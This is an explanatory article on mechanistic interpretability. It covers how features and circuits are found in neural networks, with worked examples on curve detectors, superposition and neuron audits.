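# How interpretable features are produced inside neural networks, and how the mechanisms behind them are found

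## What a feature is, and what it takes to explain where it comes from

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the quantities inside a trained neural network to learn how it computes its outputs. Engineers write the training procedure, but training sets the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, and no person decides what any single one will do. Some internal quantities still track things a person can name, such as a curve in an image, a rhyme, or the length of a line of text. Researchers call such a quantity a *feature*.

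Knowing that a feature exists does not explain where it comes from. Its *generating mechanism* consists of the earlier features in the network that determine when it is active, the weights that connect them to it, and the procedure they carry out together. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note that anyone running a network can record every weight and activation in it, and they attribute the difficulty of explaining the network to its complexity.

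The search for the mechanisms that produce features took its present form when *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying single neurons and even single weights the way biologists study cells. Most of the vocabulary below comes from that essay or from work that followed it.

### Neurons, weights and a small worked example

A *neuron* is a unit that holds one number, its *activation*, for a given input. Neurons sit in *layers*, and a *weight* is the number on a connection from a neuron in one layer to a neuron in a later one. To compute a neuron's activation, the network multiplies each incoming activation by its weight, adds up the results, adds a constant, and replaces any negative total with zero. This last step is the ReLU, the most common form of threshold. The earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight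 is negative.

Take an invented image network with two neurons in an early layer. H is active when a patch of the image contains a horizontal line, and V when the patch contains a vertical line. A third neuron, C, sits in the next layer and receives both with a weight of 1 and a threshold of 1.2:

C = max(0, 1 × H + 1 × V − 1.2)

The table gives C for four patches, and also shows what happens if the threshold drops to 0.2.

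| Patch | H | V | C, threshold 1.2 | C, threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lines | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Horizontal line only | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Vertical line only | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the high threshold, C computes AND. It is active only when both lines are present, so it works as a crude corner detector. With the low threshold, it computes OR and is active when either line is present. The threshold alone makes this difference, because the earlier features and the connection weights are the same in both versions.

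Language models mostly use a different architecture, the *transformer*, which processes text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words). At each token the transformer keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*, and every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

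stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

An *attention head* moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It assigns each available token a share of its attention, with the shares adding up to 1, and copies over a mixture of what those tokens carry, weighted by their shares. An *MLP layer* works on one token at a time. It reads the residual stream into a wide set of neurons, applies a threshold-like function to each neuron, and writes the result back. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier components have written. This sum makes it possible to ask how much a particular head or MLP layer contributed to a feature.

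### Features as directions

In the worked example, each feature had its own neuron. But many neurons in real networks are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One proposed explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

A *direction* is a fixed set of weights for combining the neurons of a layer. Suppose two neurons have activations of 1.0 and 0.5. A feature with weights (0.6, 0.8) has a strength of 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0. Another feature, with weights (0.8, −0.6), has a strength of 0.5 for the same activations. Calculating either strength requires both activations. There is even less reason to look at single coordinates in the residual stream, because no operation in the transformer acts on them individually the way the threshold function acts on each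 neuron in an MLP layer.

Definitions of a feature differ in how much they require. For Olah and colleagues, a feature is any number computed from the input, and a *meaningful* feature responds to some property that a person can put into words. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a feature's activation must predict the presence of a concept and also affect behaviour connected with it. They also treat the idea that features are directions in activation space as an approximation that holds in some settings. Some quantities appear to lie along a curve or surface in that space, called a *manifold*, and no single direction captures them.

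Nobody hands the researcher a list of the directions. The most common tool for finding them is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild *h* as a sum of directions from a learned dictionary, using the entries of *z* as strengths. In the standard version, training minimises

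‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the total strength of the active entries, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. Other versions simply keep the *k* largest entries and discard the rest, with *k* commonly between 32 and 150. Researchers then collect the inputs on which a dictionary entry is most active and give it a name.

A sparse autoencoder provides candidate features and a description of when each is active. It doesn't explain where they come from, because it receives activations from one place in the network and does not model the computation that produced them. Researchers built transcoders, which imitate what an MLP layer does, partly to fill that gap. Researchers also disagree about whether the features a sparse autoencoder finds are the units the network itself uses.

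### Three questions about one feature

People often confuse three questions about a feature: when it is active, which earlier features and weights make it active, and what procedure those parts carry out. They can mistake a good answer to the first for an answer to all three.

Researchers can answer much of the first question by observation. They can gather inputs that activate the feature strongly and others that activate it moderately, since the moderate ones may reveal a looser rule than the strongest examples suggest. They can also draw synthetic inputs and vary them, or adjust an image step by step to maximize the feature's activation. Olah and colleagues used all of these methods, but they concede that the feature could still have a rare second cause of activation that nobody tested.

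To answer the second question, an investigator has to look at earlier features. On the patch with both lines, H contributes 0.9 to C and V contributes 0.8, against a threshold of 1.2. For neurons in adjacent layers, that is the whole calculation. In a deep network, the route from an earlier feature to a later one may pass through many attention heads and MLP layers, and the size of the contribution then depends on the input. The two contributions also explain nothing until the investigator knows what H and V respond to. The first question therefore comes up again for every earlier feature, and the investigator has to decide how far back to go.

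Researchers usually draw the answer as a *circuit*, meaning a part of the network shown as units and the connections between them. A circuit diagram may not specify a procedure, however. The two versions of C would have the same diagram, with H and V each pointing to C with a weight of 1, although one version computes AND and the other OR. An answer to the third question has to state the rule ("active only when both lines are present"), which is useful because it covers cases nobody has looked at. The rule should predict what editing a weight will do, and Olah and colleagues argue that this test makes claims about circuits falsifiable. If the circuit is small enough, researchers can also set new weights by hand from the description alone and compare the result with the original.

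*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the general routine as reverse engineering, in which researchers split the network into parts, describe what each part does, and then check the description. It also distinguishes explanations of what makes a part active from explanations of the part's effects later in the network. Describing a generating mechanism is the first kind of explanation, and someone could know every effect of a feature on the output without knowing anything about where the feature came from.

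Checking matters because different procedures can give the same outputs. A network might detect corners by combining lines or by comparing each patch with stored corner shapes, and the two methods could give the same outputs on almost all ordinary images. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a described mechanism matches the one the network uses. Matching outputs cannot establish faithfulness, so researchers intervene on the network's parts.

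### Ablation, activation patching and steering

*Ablation* means removing a component or feature to see what changes. Setting H to zero on the patch with both lines lowers the corner detector, C, from 0.5 to 0, so C depended on H on that patch. In the low-threshold version, the same ablation lowers C from 1.5 to 0.6, and C stays active because V alone is enough to activate it.

Real transformers contain similar redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe backup heads, which do little until an experimenter disables the head that normally performs the task. In one study they cite, this compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect, so the disabled head looked less than a third as important as it was.

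Zero is also an arbitrary replacement value, so many researchers use the component's average activation instead. Suppose H averages 0.5 over a large set of images. Replacing its activation with that average leaves the corner detector C at 0.1, so checking only whether C is active would give opposite results for the two kinds of ablation.

*Activation patching* copies an internal activation from one run of the network into another. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one MLP layer, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, replacing that layer's output with the saved one. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", the layer carries information about the landmark. Components that represent what the sentences share, such as being in English or concerning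 a location, behave the same way in both runs, so they don't affect the comparison. Zeroing the layer would have disrupted this shared information along with the information about the landmark.

The direction of copying changes what the result means. Copying from a normal run into an altered one tests whether an activation is *sufficient to restore* the behaviour, and copying from the altered run into the normal one tests whether the activation is *necessary to maintain* the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with AND and OR gates, and the invented neuron C can act as either, depending on its threshold. Here the normal run is the patch with both lines, and the altered run is the blank patch. With the high threshold, C acts as an AND gate. Copying H = 0.9 into the blank run leaves C at 0, while copying H = 0 into the normal run switches C off. With the low threshold, C acts as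 an OR gate. The first copy raises C from 0 to 0.7, and the second leaves it active at 0.6. A researcher who copied one component at a time could therefore miss both inputs to an AND by copying only into the altered run, or underrate both inputs to an OR by copying only into the normal run.

Patching detects only what differs between the two inputs, and it supports conclusions only about the kind of inputs tested. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which covers models of up to six billion parameters, reports that the choice of measurement and of altered input can change which components look important. The tests also usually leave part of a behaviour unexplained. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

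In *steering*, an experimenter sets a feature to a chosen strength and observes the output. If raising a "refusal" direction makes a language model decline harmless requests, the direction affects refusal. This is causal evidence about the feature's effects, but because the experimenter supplied the activation, the experiment cannot show what produces it on an ordinary input. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that steers refusal may be one of several structures in the model that affect refusal.

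Steering does help explain where a feature comes from when it is applied one step earlier. Setting H to 0.9 and V to 0.8 on a blank patch and then reading C is a direct test of the proposed mechanism. Ablation and patching can serve the same purpose if the experimenter measures the feature itself and not only the network's final output.

### The claims of "Zoom In", and what "general" can mean

Olah and colleagues made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, correspond to directions, and can be studied rigorously. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which can also be studied rigorously. The third, which they named *universality*, is that analogous features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. They compared their list to three claims about cells that the biologist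 Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, and the third was badly wrong.

The claims are hypotheses about networks in general, but the essay's detailed examples come from one image-recognition network, InceptionV1. Testing the claims requires checking how far each mechanism extends beyond the example where someone found it. A mechanism can be general in more than one way.

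An explanation of where a feature comes from may hold across inputs. A circuit traced on one sentence shows how the network processed that sentence, but the network may process another sentence differently. Researchers therefore also look for circuits across many examples of a task and average the contributions, which supports a broader claim but hides differences between examples.

The same mechanism may also apply to several related features. Olah and colleagues use the word *family* for features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing, such as one shape at different angles. If rotating the weights behind one member gives the weights behind the next, a single description explains the whole family. This greatly reduces the number of separate explanations needed when a network has thousands of features.

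Universality is the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks. In 2020, *Zoom In* described its own evidence for this as anecdotal: a couple of simple visual features that recurred in several image networks. This kind of generality is also the hardest to define. The order of heads and neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the third head of a layer in one model to match the third head in another. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) suggests five ways in which parts of two models might correspond: they might perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy similar regions of the space of weights.

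Trott then tried some of these on a simple component, the attention head that attends to the previous token. The models were four sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs of each size that differed only in random seed. In all four sizes, these heads tended to emerge after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all the runs accounted for 95% of the variation in how strongly the best head attended to the previous token. Larger models developed the heads earlier and to a higher peak. The heads' location in the network varied much more. The result is encouraging but modest, because the models shared an architecture and training data and, as Trott acknowledges, a head's attention pattern does not by itself establish its function.

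Barez and colleagues similarly find that the wider evidence gives more support to *weak* universality, in which networks converge on the same algorithms but encode them differently, than to *strong* universality, in which their internal representations converge too. Olah and colleagues did not think their programme depended on universality being true. If it turned out to be mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society and hope those models stopped changing every year.

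## Curve detectors in an image network: reading the mechanism from the weights

The corner detector C in the worked example had two incoming connections, both from named inputs. A neuron in a real image network can have thousands of incoming weights, and nobody knows in advance what the earlier neurons respond to. In 2020 and 2021, a group of researchers, most of them at OpenAI, studied in detail ten neurons that respond to curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Much of the field has since moved on to language models, but this is still the easiest example of reading a mechanism from the weights to follow.

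Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose to study curves in *Curve Detectors* for practical reasons. Most researchers accepted that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted claims about neurons that detect ears or cars, and curves fall somewhere between. Curves are also easy to draw to specification. Curve neurons are only a few layers above the pixels, so a researcher can trace every connection back to the image.

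InceptionV1 is a *convolutional* network, meaning it applies the same weights at every position in the image. One curve neuron can therefore detect curves anywhere in the image, and researchers have to understand it only once.

### Establishing the feature

The ten neurons are in layer mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels and prefers its own orientation. When the researchers adjusted images to maximise a neuron's activation, they got curves every time, even after they added a term that rewarded variety. This is evidence that nothing else activates the neuron as strongly, but it doesn't show how the neuron behaves on ordinary photographs, which rarely activate it that much.

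The researchers studied one neuron, 3b:379, which is active in about 11% of cases across the dataset. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves more than 45 degrees off the preferred orientation. Patches that activated the neuron strongly were reliably curves. Weak activations are harder to interpret and far more common. To account for how common they are, the researchers multiplied each activation level by its frequency, which gives its share of the neuron's average output. Curves and imperfect curves contributed 55% of the total.

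The researchers attributed the remainder to labelling mistakes and noise. They had some evidence for this, because when they traced activations back to the previous layer, as in the worked example, they found faint curves in many patches that Cammarata had labelled as something else. He had begun to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves. Many of the photographs that activate 3b:379 most strongly show clocks, but tracing showed that the contributions came from the curves in those photographs. Still, 55% is lower than most people would expect of a neuron called a curve detector.

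Photographs don't come with labels for radius and orientation, so the researchers also drew their own curves. The best drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for the dataset. Activation depended heavily on orientation and very little on colour or brightness. The drawings also showed a weakness in the detectors, because barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

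Angles were a harder test because the neurons might have responded to any shape that pointed the right way. They responded to an angle when one of its sides ran along a tangent (a straight line that just touches the preferred curve), and they responded most when the whole angle resembled the curve. The response grew as the researchers rounded off the corner.

To compare the ten neurons, the researchers took photographs that activated one of them, rotated the photographs, and recorded the activations of all ten. As one neuron's activation fell, the activation of the neuron with the next orientation rose. The researchers plotted each neuron's activation against orientation, which gives a *tuning curve*, a tool from visual neuroscience. Each curve had a single bump around the neuron's preferred angle.

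### Reading the weights

A neuron in mixed3b takes its input from a 5×5 window of positions in the previous layer. Its total before the threshold is

total = b + Σₖ Σᵢⱼ Wₖ[i, j] × aₖ[i, j]

where aₖ[i, j] is the activation of earlier neuron k at one position in the window, Wₖ[i, j] is the weight for that neuron at that position, and b is a constant. Each earlier neuron thus has 25 weights, and a researcher can lay them out as a small picture.

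In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues examined the weights between pairs of curve neurons in adjacent layers. The late neurons get most of their input from line detectors and cruder curve detectors in the previous layer, mixed3a. When the early and late neurons prefer similar orientations, the positive weights follow the late neuron's preferred curve, with zeros and small negative weights around them. The late neuron therefore adds up evidence for a similarly oriented piece of curve at each point along the arc. When the early neuron prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative.

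The table shows invented weights from an early arch detector to a late neuron that prefers arches. It covers the top three rows of the window, and the weights in the other two rows are zero.

| | Far left | Left | Centre | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Row 3 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

If an arch runs through the five positive positions and the early detector has an activation of 1 at each, the total is 1.7. A straight horizontal line along the top row activates the early detector only weakly, say at 0.3, and contributes 0.33. But a straight line looks as much like a shallow U as like a shallow arch, so it also activates the early U detector at 0.3. If the U detector's weights are the same table with the signs reversed, it contributes −0.33 and the two contributions cancel. Without the U detector's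 negative weights, the late neuron would be slightly active for every horizontal edge. The cancellation in InceptionV1 is less exact, and its curve neurons respond partially to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations.

*Curve Detectors* reports that the early detectors in mixed3a have "echoes", weak responses to curves 180 degrees from the preferred orientation, and that the detectors in mixed3b have none. Inhibition from opposed curves would also explain this difference.

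If an early detector's orientation is slightly off, its positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc it lines up with better. This account is incomplete. The 5×5 pictures come from multiplying together two successive steps of the network, which leaves out one threshold between them, and the researchers did not understand the role of a long tail of small weights from other neurons.

### Rotated copies and unions over cases

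Ten neurons might have needed ten explanations. In fact the weights behind one curve detector are roughly a rotated copy of the weights behind another. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, call this *equivariance* and start from the standard mathematical definition:

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

Here x is the image, f(x) lists the activations of the ten curve neurons at one position, and g is a rotation. On the left, g rotates the image around that position. On the right, it moves each activation in the list to the neuron for the rotated orientation. The two sides agree, at least approximately, and the reason lies in the weights:

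W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

The weights from early neuron a to late neuron b match those between their rotated counterparts, T(a) and T(b), once the 5×5 grid of weights is rotated by the same angle. For example, four early and four late detectors, each group spaced 90 degrees apart, have 16 sets of weights between them. If the rule held exactly, four of those sets, one for each angle between an early neuron and a late one, would give the other twelve by rotation.

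The researchers compare this to reverse engineering a program and finding the same function pasted in many places. But they demonstrated the curve case on four detectors chosen for their clean weights and even spacing, and they warn that a family can have missing members or a member with slightly different wiring. Researchers also have to find the family first, which can mean going through a great many neurons.

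InceptionV1 also has rotated families of line detectors and of detectors for a change from fine to coarse texture, and other families that vary by hue, size or left-right reflection. To check that they weren't imagining these families, the researchers trained a new network in which half the neurons had 16 rotated copies by design. They described its accuracy as abysmal, but it still learned counterparts of several InceptionV1 families, including curve detectors.

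Rotated versions of a feature can also combine into one that responds regardless of rotation. Curve detectors at many orientations feed a circle detector, and this arrangement builds small-circle detectors from small-curve detectors in early layers and large-circle detectors from large-curve detectors in later ones. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs*, a 2022 study of the older image network AlexNet, tested a similar idea by removing the weights that a circle detector didn't need to respond to particular arcs. Arcs at different rotations depended on separable sets of weights, while arcs of different sizes at the same rotation depended on the same set.

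Another recurring pattern is what Olah and colleagues call *unioning over cases*. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to dog heads whichever way they face. The weights show two mirrored pathways over three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. The neuron then takes excitation from both. A network could also detect heads facing either way more crudely, by responding to any jumble of snout, eyes and fur regardless of their positions.

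The position of the parts also matters. Units for a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side. In the final step, the excitatory regions for the two cases extend in different directions from the centre, so that the snouts meet at the same point. Some connections bypass the two pathways, so they are not the whole mechanism, but intervening on the network still supports the account. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 conference talk, Olah reports that removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

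### Writing the weights by hand

The group's strongest test was to build curve detectors from their description alone. They wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network according to their account of the algorithm. Olah's talk describes the result as a clean-room reimplementation (a rebuild from a description, without copying the original) of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. Families of neurons make this easier, since a program can rotate a template instead of setting each neuron individually.

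In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) found that the artificial neurons' responses to drawn curves approximated those of the natural neurons across a range of radii and orientations. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah calls the ability to write weights by hand "a very high standard" of understanding.

It is a high standard, and the match is better evidence than matching outputs usually are, because the researchers derived the description from the network's weights rather than its behaviour. But the comparison only covers how the neurons respond to drawn curves. It doesn't measure how well InceptionV1 would classify photographs with the artificial neurons in place of its own. The program also contains only what the researchers understood, and the small weights they couldn't explain may matter for messier images.

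*Curve Detectors* also doesn't settle why the natural neurons respond slightly more when short lines stick out at right angles to the curve, like the markings around a clock face. The paper calls this *combing* and offers several possible explanations. The network might use it to detect spoked wheels or fur, or it might be a by-product of a convenient way to wire up a curve detector. Combing occurs in curve detectors from many models, including some trained on photographs of places instead of objects.

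### Curve detectors that no single neuron carries

The ten neurons' tuning curves left two large gaps in orientation and some smaller ones. *Curve Detectors* noted that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two very different orientations, helped fill these gaps.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for curve detectors at the missing orientations. For mixed3b, Gorton trained a dictionary eight times as large as the set of neurons it described, then repeated the drawn-curve test on its features. Some features closely matched the known neurons. Others responded to curves at orientations where no neuron did, so the network represented these curves as combinations of neurons.

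One double-curve neuron split mainly into a curve detector for each of its two orientations and a leftover double-curve feature. The leftover feature might have been a failure of the autoencoder. Gorton trained two more autoencoders with heavier penalties on total feature strength. As the penalty rose, the leftover feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger. This fits with the neuron carrying two separate features, although a heavier penalty also changes which features an autoencoder learns.

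Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents examples without a systematic count. The main experiment covered only one of the layer's parallel branches in InceptionV1, on the assumption that each feature stays within a branch. A later run on the whole layer showed that many features spread across branches, and that even the most concentrated had only about 80% of their positive weight on the branch studied, so more features may be hidden. The study examines when the new detectors are active, but does not test whether their weights are further rotated copies of the same template, as equivariance would predict.

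### Why the method was hard to carry to language models

The work was slow even in InceptionV1. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. By Olah's count in 2020, the group understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers.

Language models lack most of what made curves good to study. A researcher can draw a curve and rotate it by five degrees, but can't vary irony or the subject of a sentence as simply, and no rotation turns the weights behind one language feature into the weights behind the next. The path back to the input is also longer, and because it runs through attention heads, the weights alone don't determine how strongly one feature affects another.

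The most serious obstacle to reading weights was already present in InceptionV1: polysemantic neurons, which respond to several different things. One neuron in a later layer responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To interpret a weight, a researcher has to know what the neuron at each end represents. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the connection stands for 25 possible relationships, which a researcher cannot consider separately. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) attributes the limited success of the original circuit work in later layers to these neurons. As an alternative to reading weights, it removes one sparse autoencoder feature and looks for the activations in the next layer that change most.

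## The neuron that answers to cats and cars: two explanations of mixed features

The InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron after *Zoom In* described it in 2020. *Curve Detectors* reported that the curve detectors in the same network had no comparable second function. The term "polysemantic" means only that the inputs that activate a neuron seem unrelated to an observer, and it doesn't explain why training made one neuron respond to all of them.

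One explanation is superposition, in which a network that is short of neurons stores unrelated features in the same ones. A competing explanation, *recursive generalization*, is that the neuron began with one feature and extended it to related inputs, and that the observer has missed the relation. If this second explanation is right, researchers tracing where a feature comes from can go on reading neurons and weights directly, as they did for curves. Under superposition, they would first have to separate the features that share neurons, because a weight between two neurons means little until then.

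### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks small enough to show superposition in full. Such a network receives a list *x* of feature strengths, compresses it into a shorter list of numbers, and tries to rebuild the original:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Multiplying by W compresses the list, and multiplying by Wᵀ reads each feature back along its direction. The entry of WᵀW for features *i* and *j* is the dot product Wᵢ · Wⱼ, which measures their *interference*, or how much of one leaks into the rebuilt value of the other. Training adjusts W and the constants b to reduce the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

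A network with two numbers to store five features can give only two of them perpendicular directions. How many of the other three it stores depends on *sparsity*, which here means how often a feature is absent. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

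The pentagon shows why. Its five directions have length 1, are spaced 72 degrees apart and are numbered in order. The interference is cos 72° ≈ 0.31 between neighbours and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 between non-neighbours. Setting every constant in b to −0.31 cancels the interference between neighbours. The table gives the rebuilt values when each feature present has a strength of 1.

| Features present | x′₁ | x′₂ | x′₃ | x′₄ | x′₅ |
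|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that is active alone is recovered in the right place, but somewhat weakly. When features 1 and 3 are active together, both are lost. Feature 1 gets 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, which the ReLU turns into zero, and the same happens to feature 3. Feature 2 is absent from the input, but it receives 0.31 from each of them, so its output is 0.31 after the same 0.31 is subtracted.

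The arrangement helps only if such collisions are rare, so it suits rare features better than common ones. Suppose the five features are equally important and occur independently. If each is present 10% of the time, the pentagon's average squared error is about 0.12, compared with 0.27 for storing two features perfectly and guessing the average for the other three. If each is present half the time, the pentagon's error rises to about 1.47, compared with 0.75 for storing only two.

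Sharing also produces polysemantic neurons. If the first of the two stored numbers lies along feature 1's direction, it rises with features 1, 2 and 5 and falls with 3 and 4, even if those features have nothing in common. The pentagon could sit at any angle in the basic toy model, because that model applies no threshold to the stored numbers. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with a threshold there, and it developed polysemantic neurons when features were sparse. Cat faces and car fronts fit this explanation well. They rarely appear at the same place in a photograph, so a network short of neurons could use one neuron for both, and later layers could use other neurons to tell them apart.

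The toy model shows that training can produce superposition, but not that superposition accounts for the neuron in InceptionV1, because the experimenters chose the toy model's features and how often they occurred. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis and point out that polysemantic neurons alone don't establish it.

Neurons can look mixed even when there is no shortage of space. The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), from the earlier example of features as directions, are perpendicular, so two features stored along them don't interfere. Two neurons hold two features, yet each neuron responds to both. *Superposition* is therefore the wrong word for much of what people use it for, which is why the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* separates superposition from polysemanticity. A comment on the post adds another possibility,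 that the neuron responds to one thing for which the observer has no concept. Someone who had never heard of entropy might see a measurement of it rise both when a system warms up and when two separate gases mix, and conclude that the instrument measured two unrelated things.

### A V shape, and neurons that grow

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata says something close to that happened with the cats and cars. Cammarata, who sorted the curve patches by hand in 2020 and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published the essay on 15 October 2026 as an informal working hypothesis. He had looked at the grid of cat and car images hundreds of times before he asked what single thing they might share and saw that the neuron detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron is also active for fox faces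 and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes push its activation the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that pool tables activate it, but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't.

These extra cases are more informative than the label itself. "V shape" would explain little if it only summarized the cats and cars that prompted it, but it also separates dobermanns from foxes, which "cats and cars" does not. It still has to account for the cat legs. Legs can form a V, but so can many other things if someone is looking for one. According to Cammarata, InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons of this kind, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share.

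Cammarata's broader claim is that a neuron grows offshoots during training, the way a branch does. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step was a small extension of the one before, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call the combination arbitrary. Cammarata traces the idea to a neglected subsection of *Multimodal Neurons*, a 2021 paper he worked on, and says he can now watch this growth by examining networks during training.

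He also blames the tools for making some neurons look mixed. In a frontier language model, he found a neuron that was active mostly on "pr", but also on strings of encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. It looked like the arbitrary mixture he had been searching for, but decoding the addresses and translating the Bengali revealed more "pr" words. Another neuron, which tracks the Titanic, seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool examined only the words before each activation, while the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

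The essay's best evidence against superposition in InceptionV1 comes from retraining. The last layer of the original network had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata applied later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, kept the model size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The toy model suggests that a smaller network should pack more unrelated features into each neuron. In Cammarata's smaller networks, neurons instead covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, while the larger networks had several neurons for specific kinds. But Cammarata largely judged the neurons' interpretability himself, and his results are for image networks.

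Gorton split the double-curve neuron mainly into two single-curve features. This favours superposition, or at least a mixture that isn't an obvious extension of one idea. But Barez and colleagues note that dictionary-learning methods such as sparse autoencoders can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so the split isn't conclusive evidence.

### The audits, and what they count

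Cammarata's claims about language models rest on audits of individual neurons. In 2023, an automated project he started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, were interpretable by its most generous measure. He has since examined a random sample of 500 with current AI tools and now estimates that about 70% have one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports. For the newer Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

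A *neuron pole* is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in InceptionV1 can't go below zero, but many recent language models compute each MLP activation as a product of two sums:

a = SiLU(g · r) × (u · r)

Here r is the token's residual stream after rescaling, g and u are the neuron's two sets of weights, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to the ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate. When it is open, the sign of the second factor determines whether the neuron adds its output vector to the stream or subtracts it, and the two signs can occur on quite different inputs. A neuron with one role when positive and an unrelated role when negative therefore counts as two poles with one role each, so a claim about 90% of poles is weaker than the same claim about 90% of neurons.

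*One main job* is also a generous category, because it allows small related offshoots. The Titanic neuron, for example, activates weakly on stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what the auditor regards as one thing, such as whether similar idioms in two languages count once or twice. In smaller sets he studied more closely, counting only strong activations, he found that about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures.

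The 1.7% and 90% figures therefore measure different things, as *I Can See Everything*, a long and broadly favourable review of the essay, also points out. The first is for neurons in GPT-2 XL, and the second is for poles in Qwen3-32B. Most importantly, the tests differ. In the 2023 project, a language model wrote a description of each neuron, which had to be good enough to simulate the neuron's activations on text. An auditor asking whether a neuron has one main job can say yes even if no short description would predict how strongly it responds to each word. The 70% figure for GPT-2 XL is a fairer comparison because the network is the same, but the tools and the standard still differ. With 500 neurons, random sampling adds an uncertainty of only about four percentage points either way, so nearly all the doubt is about the standard.

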